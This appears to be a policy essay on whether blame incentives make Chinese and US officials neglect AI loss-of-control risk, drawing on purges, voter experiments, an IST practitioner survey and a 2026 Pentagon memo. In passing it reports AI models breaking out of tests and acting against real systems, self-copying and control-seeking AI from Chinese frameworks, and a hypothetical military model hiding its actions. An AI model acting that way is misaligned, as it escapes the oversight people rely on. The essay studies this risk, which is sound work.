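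**Qin Gang**, a former spokesman and ambassador to Washington, lost his job as foreign minister in July 2023 after seven months. USIP's *What Does Qin Gang’s Removal Mean for China’s Foreign Policy?* (2023) mentions rumors of an extramarital affair, but suggests that he may also have handled Washington badly, in particular by responding weakly when President Biden called Xi a dictator. The second explanation would fit a penalty for softness, but the party has never given a reason. When he left its Central Committee a year later, the official statement still called him "comrade" (The Star, *China’s Communist Party removes ex-foreign, defence ministers from top body*, 2024).

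Liu Jianchao at first seems the best example of a diplomat who suffered for being mild. He ran the party department that deals with foreign political parties, and many people expected him to become foreign minister. In July 2025 he said it was "unimaginable" that China and the United States would ever go to war. Within weeks the authorities took him away for questioning and searched his house, according to Reuters' *Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say* (2025). His department had a new head by the end of September.

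Reuters' sources didn't know why the authorities had questioned Liu. Salvi's *Beijing purges hit foreign minister-in-waiting* reports speculation that he was too close to Washington or had promoted himself too energetically. Trivium China's *Frontrunner for foreign minister reportedly detained by authorities* (2025) cautions that he might only have been helping with someone else's case. His mild manner had also not kept him from becoming a leading candidate for foreign minister.

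These careers don't establish that China punishes diplomats for softness. Zhao's suggests that aggression helps a diplomat advance while the leadership wants it. The secrecy around Qin and Liu may itself encourage caution, because colleagues who don't know what the offense was have reason to avoid anything it might have been.

### Purges in the army

The army's leaders have fared worse than the diplomats. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Six officers served under him there in 2022. Only one remains, according to CECC's *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin from a US congressional commission. The latest to leave were Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both came under investigation in January 2026, and China's legislature dismissed them from their state posts in August, as Caixin's *China Removes Zhang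 Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reported.

OPB's *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026) says analysts see the purges as an attempt to reform the military and ensure loyalty to Xi. Corruption in the Chinese army is real, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether any of these officers were purged because of advice they gave. Still, the officers who replace them have good reason to avoid contradicting Xi.

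That could distort advice in either direction. Officers who think an invasion of Taiwan would fail may keep quiet, which makes the United States and its allies look weaker than they are. Officers may also keep quiet if they think Xi overrates American hostility, and their silence makes these countries look more threatening than they are. Latham's model of deference would predict both distortions.

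### Chinese official texts on AI loss of control

Chinese agencies' documents discuss loss of control quite openly, which they would be unlikely to do if fear of blame made the agencies ignore diffuse hazards. In September 2024 a national standards committee on cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which described AI systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and called for guarding against risks to human survival.

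This is evidence against the prediction that security agencies will recast misalignment as the work of hackers or foreign powers, because the danger described does not require an attacker. Some other texts are vaguer. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo session on AI that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. The national emergency plan, revised earlier that year, includes AI risks, and the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for monitoring and assessing them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is often unclear whether such passages are about runaway systems, cyberattacks or forbidden speech.

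The framework is not binding, and China's binding rules mostly address other problems. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and they don't apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A model could therefore escape control inside a laboratory without ever being subject to the rules. The science ministry's ethics rules, also from 2023, come closer to addressing loss of control, because they require expert review of some highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health.

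Several bodies share responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services and guided the work on the framework. The industry ministry promotes AI companies and helps set their standards, the science ministry oversees research ethics, and the police and the Ministry of State Security deal with crime and spying. An official at the Cyberspace Administration has an obvious reason to fear a chatbot that criticizes Xi, but it is much less clear who would be held responsible for a model that copied itself out of a company's computers.

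Targets for AI adoption are more precise. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Local officials can show their superiors progress toward these targets. The framework sets no comparable numerical target for control, so ambitious officials will probably put adoption first, even if they take its warnings seriously. The leadership may also have judged that China gains more from rapid adoption than it risks, which would explain the documents equally well.

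### Blame without elections

China's handling of epidemics shows that a one-party state can punish officials for neglecting a diffuse hazard. In April 2003 the leadership removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing after officials concealed the spread of SARS. In February 2020 it replaced the party chiefs of Wuhan and the surrounding province over Covid. But the penalties came only after the outbreaks had grown too large to hide. In early January 2020, Wuhan police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who warned colleagues about the new disease. At that point, raising a false alarm looked riskier to a local official than staying silent.

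So asymmetric blame doesn't need elections or a free press, but it works differently without them. In Washington, a senator or a journalist can accuse an official of softness even when the president wants to cooperate with the rival. In Beijing, officials mainly have to fear blame from their superiors, and what they are blamed for can change as quickly as the leader's position. Zhao's aggressive style, for example, helped his career in 2020 but had apparently begun to hurt it by 2023.

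The same concentration of power could make loss of control affect officials' careers sooner than in the United States. If Xi ordered the Organization Department to judge officials by whether AI developers in their area passed safety tests, those officials would almost at once have a reason to care about loss of control, but also a reason to hide failed tests.

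## Experiments and voting studies on reward and punishment

Unlike Chinese officials, American officials ultimately work for a leader who needs votes, so part of the penalty for looking soft should start with voters. Researchers can test for this by describing the same leader to different groups of people, with one detail changed, and comparing their reactions.

### Why candidates want to look tough

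Nobody knows which crises a president will face, so voters have good reason to judge candidates on character as well as policy. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Jeffrey Friedman (2022) tested whether hawkish positions make candidates look strong even when voters don't want the policies. In spring 2021, 1,000 Americans read online profiles of invented presidential candidates, each listing five foreign policy positions chosen at random from 52. They rated how vigorously the candidate would promote American interests and how likely the candidate was to back down when challenged. Friedman averaged the two ratings into a four-point measure of strength. Respondents also said how much they agreed with the candidate's positions.

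Respondents rated candidates with five hawkish positions 0.41 points stronger than candidates with five dovish ones, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. They agreed with the two sets of positions almost equally. For example, candidates who wanted to keep troops in Afghanistan looked stronger than those who wanted to withdraw them, although respondents, if anything, favored withdrawal. Hawkish positions raised perceived strength on all 26 issues in the experiment.

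Looking strong doesn't necessarily win votes, so Friedman also used data on 8,480 respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, between 1980 and 2008. People were more likely to vote for the candidate they expected to spend more on defense, even after Friedman allowed for their party, their ideology and their own views on defense spending. Perceived strength accounted for about half of this advantage, but the estimate was very imprecise. Party loyalty affected how strong a candidate seemed about seven times as much as expected defense spending did.

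John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign deliberately used a hawkish position in this way. Kennedy promised a military buildup, although only 22 percent of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defense. His advisers worried that voters saw Richard Nixon as tougher on communism. One adviser, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that positions on particular issues would directly change few votes and that Kennedy should use foreign policy "to enhance his image". Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can tell whether the promise decided the result.

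So a president can benefit from hawkish policies that most voters don't want. YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026) asked about half of a sample of 1,107 Americans in March 2026 whether they were hawks or doves, and only 20 percent leaned toward hawk. An official who proposes restraint may make the president look weak even when the public prefers that policy.

### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

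Nixon's trip to Beijing popularized the idea that a hawk can cooperate with a rival with less political damage than a dove. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea in a series of experiments. In one of them, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027, described as either a hawk or a dove, who was in a dispute with China over the Arctic. In half of the versions he withdrew troops and canceled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

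Mattes and Weeks reported the results in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points for a dove but by only 12 for a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost support, the dove much more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular than if he had done nothing.

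This is some of the clearest evidence that a penalty for softness exists, at least for presidents in a survey. The hawk also lost approval until China responded well, so the study doesn't show that a hawk can always cooperate safely. In a 2019 follow-up with 1,455 people, respondents disapproved of reconciliation more when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they expected the other country to break its promises.

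Voters may have a sensible reason for trusting hawks more. In an invented example, half of all opportunities for a deal with a rival are good. A hawk proposes a deal in 60 percent of the good cases and 5 percent of the bad ones, while a dove proposes one in 95 percent of the good cases and 60 percent of the bad ones. Voters who can't judge the deal should conclude that a hawk's proposal has a 92 percent chance of being good and a dove's only a 61 percent chance. Mattes and Weeks found support for this explanation. Respondents were more confident that reconciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

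Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Two countries that distrust each other have two chances to cooperate, and voters in one of them choose between a hawkish party and a dovish one after seeing the first result. If trust is low but conflict is damaging, a moderate leader from the hawkish party is the most likely to initiate cooperation. A dove is better at getting the rival to cooperate at first, but cooperation lasts longest if a hawk began it. One plausible reason is that a dove's opponents can campaign against the policy, while a hawk's opponents probably wanted it all along.

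Whether a reputation for toughness helps a leader get better terms depends on how voters judge leaders, though. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks agree to more conciliatory deals than doves if voters choose leaders based on what they expect them to do in the future instead of on past results.

Hawks' advantage also depends on voters knowing less than the leader. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks shouldn't have this advantage with experienced elites, who can judge the case for cooperation themselves. Leaders who don't face voters have less need of a hawkish reputation, so doves should be better placed to make peace in autocracies. In Goldfien's two supporting cases, elected hawks made peace with doves who faced little electoral pressure. Ronald Reagan did so with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin did so with Egypt's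 Anwar Sadat.

If Goldfien is right, a dovish official should have less trouble persuading a well-informed boss than a dovish president has persuading the public. But a boss who privately agrees may still reject the proposal because voters won't trust it. An official can reduce that risk by having a hawk propose it, or by building a hawkish record first, as Bessent may have done before the AI talks with China.

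### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Natural disasters are a better test of whether voters care when a government neglects a hazard with no enemy behind it, which an experiment about China can't show. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) combined election results from nearly all of America's 3,141 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and examined how changes in spending within a county affected the vote for the president's party.

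Healy and Malhotra found that doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no clear effect on the vote. They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different election each time, and never found a reward for preparedness that was distinguishable from zero.

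They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They compared damage in each county with what the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent increase in spending reduced later damage by about 0.1 percent. But disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, so even a small percentage reduction was worth far more than it cost.

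The estimate is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so another billion dollars might have achieved less per dollar. It also comes from spending records rather than a randomized experiment. But even if the return were much lower than $15, preparedness would still be very good value.

Federal spending moved in the direction voters rewarded. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent one cent, or five cents including firefighting grants that were mostly related to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall in preparedness during George W. Bush's first term to a shift in priorities toward terrorism. That fits the claim that officials neglect diffuse hazards when they have an enemy to fight, although the September 11 attacks had just made terrorism an obvious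 priority.

Blame also seems to have influenced the choice. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency began to emphasize relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Critics complained about how the government treated victims afterward, not about its failure to prepare.

Several things could explain why preparedness earns no votes. A family can spend a relief check itself, but it shares a flood barrier with everyone nearby. The barrier may not be needed until the president who paid for it has left office. And when it works, voters can't see how bad the flood would have been without it. An AI safeguard that prevented a loss of control would have the same problem, because people would see nothing unusual when it worked.

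Bechtel and Mannino later found that Americans who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), people resisted the spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about it. If so, governments might win more support by explaining what preparedness achieves. That would be easier than overcoming the suspicion of politicians' motives in Gailmard and Patty's model.

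Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness, according to a summary in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the election results, because people can value preparedness when asked about it in a survey and forget about it when they vote. But if legislators are wrong about what voters want, they neglect preparedness partly because of a penalty or lack of reward that they only imagine.

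### How people react to bad results

Prevention also suffers because its failures attract more attention than its successes. In a Danish experiment on this kind of negativity bias, Asmus Leth Olsen (2015) told some citizens that 90 percent of a hospital's patients were satisfied and others that 10 percent were dissatisfied. The second group judged the hospital more harshly, although the two statements mean the same thing. People who had worked in a hospital reacted less strongly, so experience may protect some officials from this error in their own field.

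Elections show a similar imbalance. When the British government published ratings of English local authorities, Oliver James and Peter John found that ruling parties lost votes in authorities rated poor but gained none in those rated excellent. Berry and Howell, cited by Healy and Malhotra, found that American voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only when the media had made education a prominent issue. Bad results that receive no coverage may therefore do an official little harm.

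Voters also punish hawkish policies that turn out badly. Karol and Miguel estimated that American casualties in Iraq reduced George W. Bush's share of the 2004 popular vote by nearly two percentage points. Bush still won, but a president who expects a war to go badly has an electoral reason to avoid it. This helps explain why leaders who want to look tough often stop short of fighting.

This limits the claim that blame is asymmetric. Voters seem to punish harm they can see, whether it came from too much caution or too much confrontation. They may therefore not punish a hawk whose policies do harm that is less visible than a war.

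People also need to know whom to blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Malhotra and Kuo asked survey respondents which officials were most at fault. When respondents learned the officials' parties, they tended to blame the opposing party. Information about the officials' jobs made them pay more attention to each official's responsibilities. This fits the penalty model, in which naming a responsible official makes harm easier to trace.

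Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for car accidents in which a human driver and an automated system shared control and both made a mistake. People blamed the machine less than the driver. If they reacted the same way to a larger AI failure, the person assigned to oversee the system could take much of the blame, even if the system had been too fast or too complex to supervise properly. Officials who expected this would have reason both to take oversight seriously and to refuse the job.

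### Do errors of judgment favor hawks?

Officials could lean toward confrontation even if nobody rewarded or punished them. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed biases found in many experiments and argued that all of them make people more receptive to hawkish advice.

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. In an experiment that Ifat Maoz and colleagues published in 2002, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace proposal less favorably when they believed Palestinians had written it. People also tend to see a rival's harmful actions as deliberate hostility and overlook the pressures the rival is under.

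Another bias is a willingness to gamble to avoid a loss. If people must choose between losing $890 for certain and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000, most choose the gamble, although its average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war may keep fighting for the same reason. Presidents' decisions in Vietnam fit this pattern, but a fear of being blamed for defeat could also explain them.

Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes how people can become overconfident by exaggerating their own strengths, their control over events and the chance of a good result. Kahneman and Renshon regarded the prediction that Iraq would be a "cakewalk" as one of many mistaken hawkish forecasts in American history. Similar optimism could make officials too confident that they can build a powerful AI system quickly and keep it under control, even if none of them were protecting their careers.

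The argument doesn't show that hawks are usually wrong, since a rival's offer may really be a trick. The same biases can also favor dovish choices. Overconfidence could make a diplomat expect too much from negotiations, and a dislike of losses might stop a leader from risking a tolerable peace. In Jeffrey Friedman's 2025 survey, officials overrated good possibilities as well as threats.

Governments usually make major decisions in groups, where colleagues might correct one another's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, tested whether they do. In three large experiments, the researchers examined the tendency to see harm as intentional, risk-taking to avoid losses, and reactive devaluation. Some groups had a hierarchy and others decided as equals.

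The groups were as biased as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced the bias. More diverse groups did no better and were slightly more likely to disagree. Wayne said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the findings challenge the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making". Groups in an experiment don't have months of staff work or rival agencies to check their facts, so a real government might do better. Still, officials can't assume that a committee's decision is free of bias.

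Training may help more. Harvard Magazine mentions an experiment at Harvard Business School in which people who had learned about overconfidence did much better in a simulated negotiation than those who hadn't. But attempts to correct biases have worked only some of the time, and they can't remove a career incentive. An official who recognizes an exaggerated estimate may still think it is the safe one to send.

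### From voters to career officials

Most of these experiments involved ordinary citizens, who had nothing at stake, but politicians don't seem to be more rational. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to citizens of the same countries. The legislators were more likely than the citizens to keep investing in a failing project, and the wording of a choice strongly affected how much risk they would take. Kertzer compared experiments on elites and the public and found that the two groups usually reacted in similar ways.

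But voters and superiors with similar psychology can still create different incentives. A voter can punish a president only by voting for someone else and has many other things to consider, while a superior can block an official's promotion over a single memo without explaining why. Superiors also know more about the official's work than voters do, so they can reward careful prevention that the public would never notice. The experiments with voters could therefore overstate or understate the penalties career officials face.

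In the most relevant experiment, Poul Aage Nielsen and Donald Moynihan gave Danish local politicians information about school performance and asked how responsible the principals were for it. According to The Mandarin's report on the experiment, performance data count against bureaucrats only when the data are bad. This suggests that career officials have more to lose from bad results than to gain from good ones.

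The Danish study also suggests why agencies might go unpunished for neglecting the risk of AI loss of control. Members of Congress would have no measure of an agency's work on AI control comparable to the school results that Danish politicians had. If nothing had gone wrong, members could easily mistake neglect for success.

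## What national security practitioners say about AI loss of control

People who work in national security might notice when an agency neglects AI control, though members of Congress may not. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, confidentially surveyed national security practitioners about AI. It invited 350 people, and 111 answered between April 30 and July 15. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who published the results in September, report that 87 percent of respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of those, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries.

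### Who chose to answer

The 111 participants are not a representative sample of security officials. IST recruited them through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even though IST offered everyone $150.

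Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100 of the 350 people invited were worried about losing control of AI and 250 weren't. If 60 percent of the worried people and 20 percent of the others answered, IST would have heard from 60 worried people and 50 unworried ones. Most respondents would be worried, although fewer than a third of the people invited were.

Peterson, Powers and colleagues (2023) used a more systematic method for the 2022 survey of senior American officials in *Policymaker Report 2022*. They first defined the pool of national security, trade and other officials they wanted to hear from. But security officials rarely answer questions about AI risk. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the IST survey, said at its launch that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners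 and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, funded the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology's project description, *AI Risk Barometer*, listed catastrophic loss of control among the project's subjects before the survey began. The authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis, and nothing suggests that they altered the results, but the funder's interests may still have influenced which questions they asked.

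Asking people directly about a danger can make it seem more prominent in their thinking than it is. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the headlines about threats to human survival.

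The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's incidents, in which AI models broke out of tests and acted against real systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that the incidents would surely have influenced the results. They probably would have raised average concern, but not everyone's. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts still thought established security measures could largely control such systems.

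### The odds they gave

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents put the chance below 1 percent |
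| What chance of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35 percent of respondents said less than 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to say |

The 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave for AI escaping human control. The press release wrongly reported it as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that it would happen within ten years, but the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen. The answers also clustered at the high and low ends, so few respondents held views close to the median.

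Respondents may not all have had the same event in mind. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the report's description of the question omits that condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that ran on a stranger's servers for a weekend before engineers shut it down would count only under the looser wording. Different interpretations could explain some of the disagreement, though the *International AI Safety Report* also says that experts' opinions on the likelihood vary greatly.

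Most respondents apparently thought AI could operate outside human control without killing millions of people, since only 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2050.

The most widely quoted result is that 61 percent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, and less than a third of everyone surveyed. About 25 of the 34 put the risk above their limit, and nine put it in the same range as their limit. Respondents chose from ranges, such as 1 percent to just under 5 percent, so someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent would be counted in the second group.

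It also covers more than loss of control. A terrorist could use AI to design a virus that killed 10 million people while the AI did exactly as instructed. Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of cases like that.

### Enemies and accidents

Seventy-two percent of respondents chose misuse of AI by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, as one of the top three threats. Disinformation came second, with 51 percent. Only 39 percent chose the risk that people gradually cede agency to AI, the same share as chose security flaws in AI systems.

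This ranking seems to support the claim that officials pay more attention to dangers with an enemy behind them, but fear of looking soft probably doesn't explain it, because the answers were confidential. Respondents may sincerely have thought adversaries were the greater danger, and they may have been right. Ceding agency is also only one way of losing control, so someone who feared a sudden escape might not have chosen it.

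When IST asked about military uses of AI, the leading worry was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders couldn't keep up, a danger that doesn't require an adversary. Sixty-two percent of respondents put it in their top three. The worry that a rival's AI would erode American technological superiority had only the third-highest average score. The 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons most feared an accidental launch or escalation, for example after a false warning from an AI system.

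Respondents weren't especially hawkish about AI policy either. When asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent favored safety and 29 percent favored speed. Only 2 percent strongly favored speed, whereas the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent opposed them.

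### What respondents wrote

The survey also included optional open-ended questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report a consensus that no framework, threshold or process exists for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. By their account, if testers found that a model used by the military was hiding some of its actions, nobody would have decided in advance whether that was enough to withdraw the model, or who would give the order.

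Respondents split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable signs would precede AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field. Their median forecast for such AI was 2032. Only 42 people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. About half said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and none were highly confident.

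It's less clear how many respondents thought agencies were neglecting loss of control. The report's summary attributes this view to most of the people who commented, but its detailed findings attribute it to "a smaller but insistent group", and there is no count. Some of these respondents worried about a slower process than an AI escaping, in which an agency hands over so much work to AI that its staff lose their skills and nobody notices which backups have disappeared.

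Others rejected the whole discussion. One wrote that human-level and superhuman AI were not useful ideas for policymaking, and others suspected companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. Another said leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and were limiting innovation. Some thought people could still manage systems that have no will of their own.

The skeptics have some support from outside the survey. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak evidence for most components of loss of control. It warns that overestimating the danger could distract regulators from more immediate harms, but says policymakers should treat its finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

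### Other surveys

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank with many former officials among its members, ran a survey at nearly the same time. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, 2026. Only 12 percent of the people who described their jobs worked for a national government, so the survey mostly reflects the views of outsiders to government. They too thought institutions were falling behind, with just 5 percent saying that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. They also thought losing control of autonomous systems was one way military AI made war between great powers more likely.

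More than 70 percent of the practitioners expected a serious AI accident to make AI governance more coherent. That fits the penalty model, in which officials have little to fear from neglecting a hazard until it does visible harm.

Existing survey answers can't show whether AI experts or security officials are more worried, because the two groups were asked about different levels of harm. The experts can look far more alarmed because, when researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 of them about 24 risks, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), that survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, whereas IST asked about 10 million deaths.

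*New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, February 2026) reports that 57 percent of the aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. The published results are about who should regulate AI, not how likely people are to lose control of it.

### From worry to action

Among the IST respondents, 87 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of AI operating outside human control within a decade, so most of them don't simply dismiss the danger. If agencies full of such people still do little about it, fear of blame becomes a more plausible reason. But the respondents may not be the people who make the decisions. IST would have gotten the same results even if the officials who wrote the Pentagon's strategy sincerely thought the danger was small.

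Respondents mostly pointed to practical obstacles. They wrote that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government depended on AI companies for information it couldn't check. Forty-eight percent named legal and regulatory frameworks as a gap in defending against AI threats. An official who wants to act may therefore have no staff who can test a model and no legal power to stop its use.

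The lack of an agreed remedy explains less. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, so they broadly agreed on a first step. They agreed much less about international coordination. On cyber risks, 93 percent of the 42 people who answered wanted some regulatory standard, but they split almost evenly among federal standards, industry-specific standards and a mixture.

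These obstacles may themselves result from weak incentives. An agency that expected to be blamed for a runaway model would have good reason to ask Congress for testers and legal powers. Without that expectation, it might go years without asking, and its staff could then truthfully say that they lacked the means to act.

The published findings include no question about careers or blame. The closest evidence is a comment that the military adopts AI slowly because "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". That suggests a fear of blame over buying AI rather than over losing control of it.

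IST could test for social pressure more directly by repeating Cerny and Truex's experiment with one group of respondents named and another anonymous. If the named group gave lower odds of losing control, or favored speed more, that would suggest people hide their worry. If the two groups answered alike, lack of authority or expertise would become a more likely explanation for inaction.

The press release says the consensus for mandatory regulation in the confidential answers has not led to broad public calls for it. The release overstates the consensus, which comes from the 42 people who answered the cyber questions. Serving officials often need permission to speak publicly, so their silence doesn't show that they fear for their careers.

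Worried people may also stay quiet because they don't know how many others agree with them. ControlAI, which campaigns about the danger of human extinction from AI, tried to change this in Britain by briefing members of Parliament and asking them to support a public statement. According to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, more than 100 had supported it by February 2026, though politicians don't need a superior's approval to sign a statement.

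Some powerful people have spoken openly about the dangers of AI. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned in his annual lecture about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a warning Lord Fairfax later quoted to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)). In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally" (*What Washington Says About AGI*). So an agency head or an elected politician can raise the subject, but a junior analyst who wanted to put the same warning in a memo would still need a superior willing to pass it on.

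## What US security directives on AI reward

Written orders partly determine what a superior will pass on. They can favor speed or caution without mentioning careers, because they set what officials must measure and which decisions they must justify.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first". His memo (Department of War, 2026) starts seven projects, ranging from giving three million staff commercial AI models to building AI agents that help run battles. Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the head of the research office. Deployment speed must be a focus of these reports.

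The Pentagon's AI office also ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the office must make this a primary criterion when buying models. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

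Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. He called for an end to "blockers to" testing and certification, among other things, which could mean cutting tests or removing whatever slows them down. He then mentioned "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he probably regarded at least some tests as obstacles. In remarks in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks".

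So officials have to explain why they withhold data, but not why they put a system into use quickly. The memo contains no measure of how often systems fail or how easily operators can stop them. A system that works badly should score poorly on mission impact, and tests Congress has written into law still apply. But a rare, serious fault might not affect the scores until it caused an accident.

Suppose a full test of a new model takes two months and finds a serious fault in one model out of 50. On a scale where 10 points end a career, missing the 30-day target costs a project leader 1 point, and fielding a faulty model costs 10. Running the test costs the leader 1 point for certain. Skipping it costs 0.2 points on average, even if investigators always trace the fault to the leader. Now suppose the fault would do 500 units of harm to the country and the delay would do 5. Skipping the test costs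 the country 10 units on average, twice as much as running it. (These numbers are invented, and if the fault were less harmful or the model more urgent, skipping the test would be best for the country too.)

### "Imperfect alignment"

In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", a term he doesn't define. AI researchers would take it to mean misalignment, and CNAS quotes the sentence in its paper on that subject.

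He may instead have meant imperfect agreement among the Pentagon's many offices, in which case he was telling staff not to wait for everyone's consent. The memo's other uses of forms of the word have this bureaucratic sense. It describes the strategy as "aligned with" the White House's AI plan and requires existing policy guidance to align with the memo. The sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, not about how models behave.

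The sentence is much less alarming on the bureaucratic reading, but the incentives hardly change, because project leaders still have to report on speed and not on control. Even on the technical reading, the sentence isn't necessarily reckless, since a slightly misaligned model that drafts supply requests may do less harm than having no model.

### Are agencies too cautious?

Annett and Giordano report that Michael thinks the Pentagon has long used too little AI. Some of its procedures are slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support secret projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model could be badly out of date before anyone in the military could use it.

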